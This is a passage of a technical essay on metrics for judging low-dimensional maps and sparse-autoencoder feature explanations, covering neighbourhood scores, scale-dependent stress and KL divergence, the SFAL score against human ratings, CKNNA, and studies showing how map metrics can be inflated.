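$$\mathrm{AUC}=\sum_{k=1}^{N-2}w_k\,R(k)\qquad w_k=\frac{1/k}{1+\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{3}+\dots+\tfrac{1}{N-2}}$$

This is a weighted average of R(k) in which the weight of each k is proportional to 1/k. On a plot with a logarithmic horizontal axis, the step from 10 to 100 is as wide as the step from 100 to 1,000, and the weights reproduce this. In a dictionary of 16,384 features they divide as follows:

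| Range of k | Share of the weight, logarithmic scale | Share of the weight, plain average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 28% | 0.06% |
| 11 to 100 | 22% | 0.5% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 22% | 5.5% |
| above 1,000 | 27% | 94% |

R Documentation's *Method AUC_lnK_R_NX* states that the weight is 1/k, not the logarithm of k as the name might suggest, and attributes the confusion to an equation in the 2015 paper. The same software also offers weighting by the logarithm, so anyone reporting this score should state which weight they used.

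In the six-feature example, R(k) is 0.79 at k = 1 and 0.58 at k = 2, 3 and 4, which gives an area of 0.68. The plain average is 0.64.

The logarithmic scale is a reasonable compromise when nobody knows which neighbourhood size matters, but it is still a choice of weights. In the large dictionary, k = 1 receives nearly a tenth of the total weight, and a tiny change in an estimated similarity can replace that single nearest neighbour. Neighbourhoods of over 1,000 features, which are hardly local, receive more than a quarter.

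### Comparing distances instead of neighbours

The older way to judge a map's overall layout is to compare distances directly. Write dᵢⱼ for the distance between points i and j in the reference space and δᵢⱼ for their distance on the map. *Stress* measures how far the two sets of distances differ. Its most popular form is called normalized stress:

$$\mathrm{NS}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i,j}(d_{ij}-\delta_{ij})^2}{\sum_{i,j}d_{ij}^2}}$$

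A score of 0 is perfect. The division is meant to make scores comparable, but it corrects only for the size of the original data, not the size of the map. A map that reproduces every distance exactly but at twice the size has a stress of 1, because each difference equals the original distance. A map that collapses all the points into one also scores 1. An exact map at ten times the size scores 9, which is much worse than the collapsed map's score.

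Smelser, Miller and Kobourov (2024), in *"Normalized Stress" is Not Normalized*, tested how much this matters in practice. They mapped 22 datasets with multidimensional scaling (MDS), which minimises stress directly, with t-SNE, and with a random layout. A sensible ranking puts MDS first and the random layout last, but normalized stress produced this order in 4.2% of cases. In 83.3% of cases, it ranked the random layout above t-SNE, whose default maps are large.

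Enlarging every map tenfold put the random layout first in 79.2% of cases. The random points started in a square of side 1, so the enlargement often brought them closer to the size of the data, while it made the MDS maps ten times too big. On the Iris dataset of flower measurements, each of the six possible rankings of the three methods occurs at some map size.

The problem also affects published comparisons. Smelser and colleagues rescored an earlier survey's maps of 17 datasets, which were made with five methods. Under normalized stress, t-SNE came last on 12 of the datasets, but it came second on 12 when the score was corrected for the size of the map.

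Their correction shrinks or enlarges the map by whatever factor α gives the lowest stress. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\alpha=\frac{\sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,\delta_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}\delta_{ij}^2}$$

Both this paper and its 2025 successor print the sum of dᵢⱼ² in the divisor, which must be a mistake. For the map at twice the right size, α should be 1/2, which the version above gives, but the printed one gives 2. Stress computed after rescaling the map by α is called *scale-normalized stress*, and it gave the expected order in 90.8% of cases at either size.

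*Shepard goodness* did about as well, at 91.7%. It ranks all pairs of points by distance in each space and takes the correlation between the two rankings (Spearman's correlation). Resizing a map doesn't change the ranking of its distances, so the score stays the same. Representational similarity analysis, which researchers use to compare neural networks, correlates distances in much the same way. A third measure, Kruskal's non-metric stress, fits an increasing curve to the distances and then measures the deviations from it. Resizing doesn't affect this measure either, and it gave the expected order in 82.1% of cases.

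The expected order is an assumption, as the paper acknowledges. In the follow-up, *How Scale Breaks "Normalized Stress" and KL Divergence*, Smelser, Gunaratne and colleagues (2025) ran a test that relies on it less. They took good maps, added more noise in each of 50 steps, and resized the result by a random factor between 0.1 and 10. Scores on the measures unaffected by resizing mostly got steadily worse, as they should. Normalized stress changed erratically, and for some methods the map seemed to improve as the noise grew.

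### KL divergence has the same fault

Stress is a global measure, but a local one can also depend on size. t-SNE turns the original distances into probabilities pᵢⱼ that are high for close pairs, and does the same for the map with

$$q_{ij}=\frac{(1+\delta_{ij}^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\delta_{kl}^2)^{-1}}$$

t-SNE then minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ), which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. Some researchers also use this divergence to judge maps from other methods, but it depends on the map's scale because the 1 in the formula for qᵢⱼ sets a fixed unit of length. On a tiny map, every δ² is negligible compared with 1, so all pairs get nearly the same qᵢⱼ. On a huge map, the 1 hardly matters.

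For KL divergence, the expected order is t-SNE, MDS, random. Smelser and colleagues found this order in 91.7% of cases at the default size and in 68.3% after enlarging the map tenfold. Searching for the size with the lowest divergence raised the share to 96.7%. Setting the largest distance in each space to 1 gave only 82.9%, because a single extreme pair then fixes the size of the whole map. The correction for stress has a formula, but this one requires a search, which relies on the divergence having a single minimum as the size changes. That held in their experiments but has no proof.

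Neighbour lists don't depend on scale, because resizing a space doesn't change which points are nearest to each other. Scale is also a problem for features, though it is harder to see than in an oversized picture. The distance between two features (1 − φ) and the distance between their explanations (1 − cosine) have no common unit, so plain stress between them would be meaningless.

Scale-normalized stress is also risky here. Its square equals 1 minus the squared cosine between the two lists of distances, and because distances are all positive, that cosine can be high even when the lists are unrelated. If the distances in both spaces vary by only 10% around their averages, unrelated spaces score about 0.14, which looks excellent. Feature distances are likely to be this uniform because most pairs have a phi close to 0. Shepard goodness is the better choice for features because it is about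 0 for unrelated spaces and doesn't change if a stock phrase raises every cosine between explanations by the same amount.

### Near or far, and who or how near

Overlap depends only on which points are near neighbours, while stress depends on the distances between all pairs of points. The two metrics therefore differ both in which pairs they cover and in whether they use distances, and either difference could be the reason when they disagree.

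| | Who is near whom | How near they are |
|---|---|---|
| Close neighbours | overlap, R(k) | overlap that also requires similar distances |
| Whole dataset | overlap of spanning trees | stress, correlation of distances |

Studies of whether neural networks become more alike as they improve have run into this problem. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* compared 204 pairs of a language model and an image model on 1,024 pictures with captions. For each measure of similarity, it computed the correlation between the score and the capability of the language model, before and after calibrating the scores by shuffling:

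| Measure | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA (global) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA (global) | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes distance (global) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two models' similarities over all pairs of items, and Procrustes distance measures how well one set of points can be rotated onto the other. The global trends shrink because these measures rise with a model's width, the number of coordinates it uses for each item. With many coordinates and few items, chance correlations add up. Raw CKA came close to 0.8 in simulations with unrelated data. More capable models tend to be wider, so some of the apparent convergence came from width. Width does not raise the chance level of neighbour overlap in this way.

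All 204 pairs still scored above chance on global measures, but the increase in global similarity with capability mostly disappeared.

The same inflation could affect feature comparisons. Comparing the decoder directions of 200 hand-checked features with the embeddings of their explanations would probably give a high CKA regardless of the explanations' content if each space had a thousand or more dimensions. Switching to an embedding model with more dimensions could raise the score further.

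The paper also reports results for a form of CKA that responds only to very close pairs and to their exact distances. After calibration, this measure showed almost no agreement between the models. Neighbour overlap survived calibration, so the models seem to agree on which items are neighbours but not on how near those neighbours are.

### Testing both distinctions together

None of these global measures ignored distances, which left one cell of the table empty. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) filled it with a measure based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the points into one connected network. A tree for 1,024 items has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that the two models' trees have in common, regardless of the links' lengths.

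On the same kind of data, again with 204 pairs of models, tree overlap rose with capability after calibration, as neighbour overlap did. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the pairs.

They then required distances to agree as well. After dividing all distances in each space by that space's 90th percentile, which removes the problem of size, they gave each shared link or neighbour the weight

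$$w_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log d^X_{ij}-\log d^Y_{ij}|}{\tau}\right)$$

where X and Y are the two models and a smaller τ is stricter. A link that is 10% longer in one model than in the other keeps 91% of its weight at τ = 1, 39% at τ = 0.1 and almost none at τ = 0.01.

| Strictness | Neighbour score that remains | Tree score that remains |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| τ = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
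| τ = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some drop is inevitable, because the weights can only lower a score. Both scales lost about the same share, and the rise with capability flattened at both, which is more informative than the drop itself. The scales diverged only at stricter settings. At τ = 0.001, all 204 pairs still had significant local agreement and 85.3% had significant global agreement. At τ = 0.0001, the shares were 89.7% for local agreement and 40.2% for global. Videos with text gave a similar pattern.

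You and your colleagues conclude that models come to share both local and global relations, but share distances much less. The claim about distances is convincing, but the one about global relations is weaker than it sounds, because a spanning tree is made largely of local links. When no distances are tied, the tree contains the link from each point to its nearest neighbour. At most two points can share such a link, so at least half of the tree's links connect nearest neighbours. A correlation of 0.968 with neighbour overlap is therefore not very surprising.

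The paper says that single links may be short and that "global" refers to the connectedness of the whole. But if the data form two well-separated clusters, only one link in the tree crosses between them, so tree overlap would barely reflect a disagreement about the arrangement of large groups.

These results favour scoring explanations by which features are neighbours. If exact distances differ even between strong models trained on huge datasets, there is little reason to expect the cosine between two short descriptions to match a phi coefficient. Distances are a poor main target, though they may still help guard against gaming.

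### What counts as far away among features

In the Swiss roll, the distance between two remote points is as meaningful as the distance between two close ones. This is not true of co-activation, because most pairs of features are almost never active together. Suppose that each of 16,384 features is active in 20 of 10,000 chunks of text. Two unrelated features would both be active in 0.04 chunks on average, so nearly all such pairs would share none. About 640 features would share a chunk with any given feature by chance. Phi would rank these above all the other unrelated features, and a different sample of text would give a different 640.

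Using decoder directions doesn't solve this. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are all nearly at right angles to each other, so ranking them by distance means little.

A global score therefore penalises explanations for failing to predict noise. Take an ideal explainer in this dictionary. Every feature has 100 genuine functional neighbours, the explanations rank all of them correctly, and the order of the remaining 16,283 features is random in both spaces. No explainer could do better, yet the summaries differ enormously:

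| Summary | Score of the ideal explainer |
|---|---|
| R(10) | 1.00 |
| R(1,000) | 0.09 |
| Area under R(k), logarithmic scale | 0.60 |
| Area under R(k), plain average | 0.03 |

Shepard goodness would be close to 0, since it uses all 134 million pairs and fewer than 1% of them carry any information. A low global score is therefore evidence of bad explanations only if the distant part of the functional ranking is reproducible. Comparing rankings from two halves of the corpus would also show whether it is. If the two rankings don't agree beyond k = 100, the explanations can't be expected to agree with either one there.

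A local score, such as R(k) at k = 10, is suited to checking single explanations. It uses the part of the ranking supported by the most data, and it depends on the details that distinguish a feature from similar ones.

Checking topic groupings, such as whether the features described as legal or medical form groups, requires a coarser score. The simplest option is to raise k to 1% of the dictionary, but in the example above that means k = 164, which reaches past the genuine neighbours. Combining features before comparing them works better. Two groups of 200 features contain 40,000 cross-pairs, and at 0.04 shared chunks per pair, about 1,600 shared occurrences would be expected by chance. Random variation would be around 40 if the pairs were independent, and somewhat more in practice. A real tendency for two topics to appear together would then stand out, even though one could not detect it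 from any single pair of features.

The researcher would group features by their explanations, measure how far co-activation between each pair of groups exceeds chance, and correlate this with the similarity of the groups' explanations. With 20 groups there are 190 pairs, and Shepard goodness becomes a sensible measure again. Li and colleagues found that code and mathematics features form a recognisable group by co-activation, which suggests that structure exists at this scale. But such a score can't validate any individual explanation, because swapping the explanations of two features in the same group wouldn't change it.

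## What happened when such scores were applied to sparse autoencoders

Mercorio and colleagues designed the Semantic-Functional Alignment Score (SFAL) as an alternative to fuzzing that uses fewer resources, and compared both scores with human ratings. SFAL appears to be the only published score that checks explanations by comparing semantic and functional neighbours. Other studies also apply neighbourhood scores to sparse autoencoders, but they compare the neighbours of inputs, such as images, so they don't directly test whether explanations are right.

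### How SFAL works and what it costs

Mercorio and colleagues used SAEs from the first layer, layers 8, 17 and 25, and the last layer of both Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each Gemma SAE has about 16,000 features and each Llama SAE about 32,000. They measured phi over 50,000 documents from each SAE's training data, cut into chunks of 256 tokens, and used NDCG to compare the resulting functional lists with the semantic ones.

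The experiments took two hours on one A100 GPU. Fuzzing the Gemma features with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap commercial model, cost about $100. If that covered all of the roughly 82,000 Gemma features, it was about an eighth of a cent per feature, less than a fifth of what Paulo and colleagues estimated for Llama 70B in 2024. SFAL is still cheaper, but the saving shrinks as language models get cheaper. Writing the explanations adds to the cost of both methods.

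Mercorio and colleagues argue that SFAL is far more scalable for dictionaries with millions of features, but this is unclear because SFAL compares every pair of features. Going from 16,384 features to 12 million multiplies the computation for fuzzing by about 730 and the number of pairs by about 540,000. Approximate nearest-neighbour search could avoid most of these comparisons, though the paper doesn't test it. The paper also seems to underestimate the computation needed to count co-activations. It assumes that 20 to 50 features are active in a typical chunk, which is normal for a single token but low for a chunk of 256 tokens, and the computation grows with the square of the number of active features.

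### Agreement with human ratings

Four experts rated a sample of explanations by comparing each with the text that most activated its feature. They scored each explanation from 1 to 4 for soundness (whether it is true of the feature's behaviour) and for completeness (whether it covers all or most of the strongest activations). Mercorio and colleagues averaged these scores into one rating per feature.

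The paper describes 100 sampled features, 20 from each of five layers, and reports results for Gemma and Llama separately. This probably means 100 features per model, but it could mean 100 in total. The significance levels fit 100 per model slightly better, because the paper gives p ≤ 0.001 for every correlation with the ratings, and with only 50 features per model the lowest correlation, 0.45, would be right at that threshold.

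Agreement between the raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.64 for Gemma and 0.57 for Llama. The paper calls this substantial, but Krippendorff considers values below 0.667 too low even for tentative conclusions. The average of the four raters' scores is much more reliable, at about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.84 for Llama if we treat alpha as the reliability of one rater. An ideal score could then reach a correlation above 0.9 with the averaged ratings, so noise in the ratings is not the main reason the correlations below fall well short of 1.

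| Score | Gemma, Pearson | Gemma, Spearman | Llama, Pearson | Llama, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| SFAL, Bilingual Emb | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| SFAL, gte-Qwen2 7B | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| SFAL, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| SFAL, Qwen3 4B | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| SFAL, Qwen3 8B | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| SFAL, Qwen3 8B with an instruction | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

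The SFAL rows differ only in the model that embeds the explanations. The embedding model's size made little difference, at least within the Qwen3 family. In the last row, the model also received an instruction for search queries, which helped on Llama but not on Gemma.

Mercorio and colleagues conclude that on Gemma, SFAL agrees with the ratings better than fuzzing does for every embedding model. This holds for Pearson's correlation, which measures how close the points are to a straight line, but not for Spearman's, which uses only the ranking and gives the gte-Qwen2 version 0.50 and fuzzing 0.56. SFAL's largest lead also shrinks from 0.19 with Pearson's to 0.07 with Spearman's, probably because fuzzing scores are heavily skewed, which lowers Pearson's correlation more. Spearman's is the more relevant measure for sorting explanations from best to worst, and on it SFAL is slightly ahead on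 Gemma and level at best on Llama.

Fuzzing also did worse here than in the study by Paulo and colleagues, where its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.69. SFAL's result is still promising for such a simple score, because it roughly matches a standard method without using a language model to compare an explanation with text.

### How much weight the comparison can bear

With 100 features, SFAL's best Pearson correlation on Gemma is 0.66 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.76), and fuzzing's is 0.47 (0.30 to 0.61). Both correlations use the same ratings, so comparing the intervals is not a proper test of the difference. A proper test also needs the correlation between SFAL and fuzzing scores, which the paper doesn't report. If that correlation were 0.3, the difference would have a p-value of about 0.03, without correcting for the choice of the best of six versions. For the versions with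 correlations of 0.63 and 0.64, the p-value would be between 0.06 and 0.08. None of the differences on Llama would be significant.

The choice of features probably favoured SFAL too. Mercorio and colleagues sampled them across the full range of SFAL scores so that the raters would see both good and bad explanations, but spreading out the values of one score tends to raise its correlation with anything related to it.

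Suppose SFAL and fuzzing each have a correlation of 0.47 with the ratings across the whole dictionary, and 0.3 with each other. If the sample makes SFAL scores 1.5 times as spread out as they are in the dictionary, and the relationships are linear, SFAL's correlation with the ratings rises to 0.62, while fuzzing's rises only to 0.54. SFAL would then look better only because of the sampling. Weighting each feature by how common its SFAL score is in the dictionary would correct for this. Llama's features were sampled the same way, and SFAL still did no better than fuzzing there.

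Pooling five layers could also produce a positive correlation even if SFAL could not separate good explanations from bad ones within any layer. Features in the first layer may mostly respond to single words, which are easy to explain, and this could raise both their ratings and their SFAL scores. The paper doesn't report correlations for individual layers, and with 20 features in each they would be very imprecise.

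The study also uses only one explanation per feature. A feature with a clear pattern is easy to explain and may also have close neighbours on the same subject. Ratings and SFAL scores could therefore rise together across features, even if replacing one explanation with a worse one hardly changed that feature's score. Testing this would require several explanations per feature.

### The missing neighbourhood size and baseline

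The paper doesn't state the length of the neighbour lists, K, and it reports no results for other lengths. *Three shades of alignment* (Pallucchini, 2025), a doctoral thesis by one of SFAL's designers, includes the same study and leaves out the same details. Anyone repeating the work has to look for the value of K in the released code.

Chance is about 0.5 on fuzzing when the score is an accuracy, but close to 0 on SFAL when the lists are short. This difference could partly explain why SFAL scores are lower overall than fuzzing scores, which the paper presents as evidence that SFAL is more selective. With lists of 1,000 and yes/no gains, SFAL's chance level on a Gemma dictionary would be 0.06. Changing the list length K could therefore move every score without any change in the explanations.

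It also affects the comparison between models. If K was the same for both, the lists covered half as large a share of Llama's dictionary as of Gemma's, which made the test harder for Llama's explanations. This may have contributed to SFAL's weaker results on Llama, but there are other possible causes. The SAEs come from different research groups, and the fuzzing scores may come from different scorers, since Mercorio and colleagues computed the Gemma scores only because Neuronpedia had none.

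There is no shuffled baseline either. The lack of a matched shuffle, among features with similar frequencies and the same top token, is more serious. Without one, SFAL's agreement with the raters could come largely from explanations that contain the right word but nothing else useful.

### Related features with unlike meanings

Mercorio and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed K may not suit features with different activation frequencies, that four raters are few, and that co-activation is an imperfect proxy for function. They attribute some of the noise in their results to pairs such as a verb and its direct object. Features for "drink" and "coffee" will often activate in the same chunk, although their explanations, "verbs of drinking" and "coffee", are accurate and quite different.

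Chunks as long as 256 tokens probably make this worse, since a feature for cooking times and one for kitchen utensils would both be active in many recipes. SFAL may therefore favour features that track a topic over features with a grammatical role. For example, the nearest neighbours of the explanation "past-tense verbs" are other explanations about grammar, but the feature itself may occur mostly alongside features for stories and news reports.

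Pallucchini adds that the evidence linking a model's internal representations to human meaning is indirect and comes from behaviour. But Pallucchini also calls the alignment "robustly proven at the behavioural level", which is too strong for correlations between 0.45 and 0.66 on samples of this size.

Unlike NDCG, trustworthiness and continuity would help separate this kind of mismatch from a wrong explanation. The table shows three invented features from a dictionary of 16,384, with K = 10. None has a functional neighbour in its semantic list, so all three have an NDCG of 0.

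| Feature | False neighbours, average places past the cutoff | Missing neighbours, average places past the cutoff | Trustworthiness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation slightly too broad | 50 | 50 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Verb with an accurate explanation | 50 | 3,000 | 0.997 | 0.82 |
| Wrong explanation | about 8,190 | about 8,190 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The semantic neighbours of the "drink" feature are verbs such as "sip" and "eat", which occur in the same passages fairly often, so they only narrowly miss its functional list and trustworthiness doesn't fall. Its functional neighbours are features for cups and cafés, whose explanations are far from "verbs of drinking", so continuity does fall. Low continuity identifies which ten missing neighbours to read, though it doesn't prove that an explanation is accurate. Continuity is also the more dependable score here because it uses semantic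 ranks, whereas trustworthiness uses functional ranks, which are mostly noise for distant features.

R(k) would put chance level at 0 for both dictionaries, and a curve over many values of k would show whether low SFAL scores come from short lists. SFAL already computes the similarity of every pair of features, so all of these scores would need only some extra sorting. Nobody appears to have published them or repeated the user study since SFAL came out in November 2025. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey from October 2026, cites SFAL, but there seems to be no direct follow-up.

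### Neighbouring images instead of neighbouring features

In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) used a neighbourhood score for a different purpose. They trained SAEs on vectors from CLIP, a network that maps images and captions into one shared space. They then used the score to test whether images that are neighbours in CLIP's space are still neighbours when each image is represented by its feature activations. The points are therefore images, and the features are the coordinates of the second space.

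Their score is centred kernel nearest-neighbour alignment (CKNNA). Let A be the set of pairs (i, j) in which image j is among the k nearest to image i in CLIP's space, and let B be the same set for the SAE's activations. Write aᵢⱼ and bᵢⱼ for the similarity of the two images in each space, after subtracting image i's average similarity to all images. Then

$$\mathrm{CKNNA}=\frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in A\cap B}a_{ij}\,b_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{(i,j)\in A}a_{ij}^2\;\sum_{(i,j)\in B}b_{ij}^2}}$$

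If all neighbours were equally similar, this would be the neighbourhood overlap Q(k). In practice, very similar pairs count for more. (The paper prints a divisor that sums over all pairs of images, which must be a slip, because identical spaces would then score far below 1.)

Zaigrajew and colleagues used k = 10 and random samples of 10,000 images. They also tried to name each feature with the common word whose CLIP vector was closest to the feature's decoder direction. They accepted a name only if its cosine similarity was above 0.42 and more than twice that of the second-best word, and if no other feature matched the word better. The table gives both results for SAEs with 6,144 features.

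| SAE | CKNNA | Features with a valid name |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, weaker sparsity penalty | 0.822 | 8 |
| ReLU, stronger sparsity penalty | 0.781 | 29 |
| TopK, 64 active features | 0.762 | 238 |
| TopK, 256 active features | 0.874 | 134 |
| Matryoshka, equal weights | 0.848 | 125 |
| Matryoshka, more weight on few active features | 0.809 | 140 |

Standard ReLU SAEs penalise the total activation. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest activations for each image, and Matryoshka SAEs learn to reconstruct the vector using several such numbers at once. The SAE with the lowest CKNNA has the most named features, and the one with the fewest named features has a CKNNA of 0.822. Across all six SAEs, the rank correlation between CKNNA and the number of named features is −0.31, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few SAEs.

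The number of valid names is only a rough measure of interpretability. As Zaigrajew and colleagues point out, the vocabulary contains close equivalents such as "blue", "blau" and "bleu". A clear feature for blue could fail to get a valid name because its second-best word is nearly as close as its best.

CKNNA could disagree with even a perfect count of interpretable features. Suppose we rotate a good SAE's activation vectors so that every coordinate becomes a mixture of thousands of features. The coordinates no longer have readable meanings, but CKNNA stays the same because it is built from the dot products between images' vectors, which rotation doesn't change. CLIP's own vectors would score a perfect 1 against themselves, although their coordinates are hard to interpret. The formula also doesn't use the features' explanations, so shuffling them among the features would leave the score unchanged.

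CKNNA is still useful for checking how much of the model's arrangement of images survives in the SAE. An SAE with readable features could still misrepresent the model, for example by putting cars and boats together when the model keeps them apart. Zaigrajew and colleagues also used CKNNA to test how many activations an image needs, keeping only each image's strongest activations and gradually increasing the number. Beyond 10 activations, the Matryoshka SAEs preserved neighbours better than the ReLU SAEs and a TopK SAE with 32 active features.

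### Neighbours in two different models

Researchers can also use neighbour overlap to compare the sparse activations of two models. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, tested whether models' nearest neighbours overlap more when an SAE first breaks their activations into features. They trained an SAE with 16,384 features on each of 30 representations from image models, language models, text-embedding models, and models such as CLIP that handle both pictures and text. They measured overlap at k = 10 on captioned pictures, averaging over ten random samples of 1,000.

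Overlap was usually higher for the sparse features than for the dense vectors, especially when one model worked with pictures and the other with text. The few exceptions were weak and mostly involved two models that worked with the same kind of data. The largest change was for ViT-MAE, a family of image models trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures. Their dense vectors had unusually low overlap with those of the other models, and the SAEs removed much of that gap.

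Bangachev and colleagues focused on neighbour lists partly because SAE activations are never negative, which puts all the sparse vectors in the same corner of the space. This can distort global measures such as CKA. The chance level is 10/999 for both sparse and dense vectors, so it does not affect the comparison.

Their explanation is that different models detect roughly the same attributes in a picture, such as a dog, grass and a ball, but encode them in different directions and with different strengths. An SAE recovers the attributes, which makes the agreement easier to measure. This is plausible, but part of the gain from the SAEs may come from removing what nearly all inputs have in common, rather than from sparsity. They discarded features active on more than 10% of inputs, and in a separate experiment, subtracting the average vector raised the overlap for every pair of models.

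A mathematical argument also supports their explanation, though it concerns global measures. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) consider two networks with the same n features, each of which packs them into m neurons through its own random combinations. The expected linear CKA between the networks is roughly m/(m + n). With 1,000 neurons and 10,000 features, it is 0.09, even though both networks represent the same features. In some of their simulations, two such networks scored lower than two that shared only some features but packed their features less tightly.

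They also tested two families of vision models, DINO and CLIP. One model's SAE activations usually predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. However, they trained these SAEs partly to reconstruct the other model's activations, which accounts for some of the advantage. They left the effect of superposition on neighbour lists to future work.

The rotation argument also applies to overlap between models. Rotating either model's sparse vectors would leave all its neighbour lists unchanged under cosine or Euclidean distance. Higher overlap therefore shows that two models organise their inputs more similarly, but it does not show that their features have clear meanings or correct explanations.

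A second experiment by Bangachev and colleagues comes closer to testing individual features, because rotation would change its result. They paired the features of two models one to one to make the paired activations as similar as possible. The similarity was thousands of standard deviations higher than after they shuffled the inputs. Like Li and colleagues' comparison of feature groups, this shows that a relationship exists, but not how strong it is for a typical pair. Even a perfect match would mean only that two features are active on the same inputs, and a language model could give both the same wrong explanation.

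## How a score can rise without better explanations

SFAL scores roughly tracked human ratings, but nobody was trying to inflate the scores. Researchers in dimensionality reduction have deliberately inflated neighbourhood scores for maps and found it fairly easy.

### Useless maps with high scores

Machado, Behrisch and Telea (2025), in *Necessary but not Sufficient*, trained neural networks to make maps that score well but look meaningless. A network can't learn to raise trustworthiness directly, because ranks change in jumps and give it no slope to follow. Their workaround has three steps:

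1. Make an ordinary map with t-SNE, UMAP, MDS or Isomap (a relative of MDS that uses geodesic distances), and compute the metric for each point.
2. Train a network to predict that value from the point's original data x and its map position y. The prediction μ̂ changes smoothly.
3. Freeze this network and train another to choose new positions ŷ that maximise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\hat\mu(x_i,\hat y_i)-\kappa\,\|\hat y_i-y_i\|^2-\ln\big(1+\|\tilde x_i-x_i\|^2\big)\Big)$$

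Here x̃ is a third network's reconstruction of the data from the map, which stabilizes training. For the first ten passes through the data, κ is 10, which keeps the new map close to the ordinary one. After that κ is 0, so the points no longer have to stay near their positions in the ordinary map.

In the resulting maps, points pile up in corners and along edges, and the classes run together. A viewer might reject such a picture, so Machado and colleagues also adjusted the maps with five rounds of a standard graph-layout method. The adjustment produced rings and dumbbells that don't exist in the data, and it hardly changed the scores. The whole process takes three to four minutes on an ordinary PC.

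The 480 experiments covered six datasets, four mapping methods, four neighbourhood sizes and five targets: trustworthiness, continuity, Jaccard overlap, neighbourhood hit (the share of a point's map neighbours that have its class label), and all four together. Each map was scored on 17 metrics.

On a dataset of human activities recorded by smartphones, trustworthiness fell by only 0.02 when it was the target, and continuity fell by only 0.01 when it was the target, although both maps had visibly collapsed. Jaccard overlap still fell by almost 0.2 when it was the target, even though that map looked the least damaged. This fits how the scores are calculated, since a near miss barely lowers trustworthiness but counts in full against overlap.

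Some scores even rose. The table shows two maps of MNIST handwritten digits, before and after training with trustworthiness as the target. The share of true neighbours is essentially neighbourhood overlap, and distance consistency is the share of points closer to the centre of their own class than to the centre of any other class.

| Score | Isomap, before | Isomap, after | t-SNE, before | t-SNE, after |
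|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 0.763 | 0.910 | 0.951 | 0.935 |
| Continuity | 0.919 | 0.870 | 0.934 | 0.903 |
| True neighbours | 0.151 | 0.292 | 0.444 | 0.338 |
| Neighbourhood hit | 0.419 | 0.609 | 0.855 | 0.675 |
| Distance consistency | 0.494 | 0.272 | 0.804 | 0.515 |
| Correlation of distances | 0.768 | 0.588 | 0.711 | 0.725 |

Trustworthiness rose in the Isomap result because the new map was better at what trustworthiness measures. The original map was poor at keeping neighbours together, and the new one keeps nearly twice as many, although its overall layout got worse. The t-SNE result is more worrying for anyone who relies on trustworthiness, because the map lost about a quarter of its true neighbours and trustworthiness fell by only 0.016.

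The method failed on Spambase, a dataset with only 57 dimensions, where most scores dropped sharply. The networks also place each point without information about the others, so a better design might inflate the scores further.

### Guardrail metrics

Machado and colleagues suggest checking eight dissimilar "guardrail" metrics together. They grouped the 17 metrics by how strongly their values correlated, then chose true neighbours, trustworthiness, continuity and scale-normalized stress to represent the four groups. They added distance consistency, neighbourhood hit, normalized stress and the Procrustes statistic, which fitted no group.

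They chose this set for variety rather than resistance to fooling, which is why it includes trustworthiness. In their examples, the clearest warnings came from distance consistency, neighbourhood hit, true neighbours and the correlation of distances, which belongs to the same group as scale-normalized stress. But no metric caught every case. For example, on MNIST, true neighbours and neighbourhood hit rose for Isomap, and the correlation of distances rose for t-SNE. Distance consistency rose for an Isomap map of another set of digits.

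This set of metrics doesn't transfer neatly to features. Machado and colleagues found that inflating neighbour-based scores tends to lower Shepard goodness and the correlation of distances, so a mix of neighbour-based and distance-based scores is harder to inflate. For features, however, noise in the distances between remote pairs dominates both Shepard goodness and the correlation of distances. Distance consistency and neighbourhood hit require class labels, which come from outside both the data space and the map. The equivalent for features would be labels that someone had checked independently of the explanations.

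### How likely this is in practice

Machado and colleagues call the chances of this happening in ordinary use "slim, but not negligible". They give the example of a t-SNE run that starts from a misleading map that already preserves neighbours, and gets stuck there.

Milder cases can occur without anyone trying to fool the metric. In *Mind the Gaps*, Ros, Arleo and Paulovich (2025) scattered 3,000 points evenly over an almost flat square and mapped them with t-SNE at its default setting. The map showed clusters separated by gaps that don't exist in the data, yet its trustworthiness was 0.9999. They proposed a metric that compares the empty triangles between points on the map with the same triangles in the original data. On this metric, where 0 is perfect, the t-SNE map scored 0.78 and a simple linear map scored 0.001.

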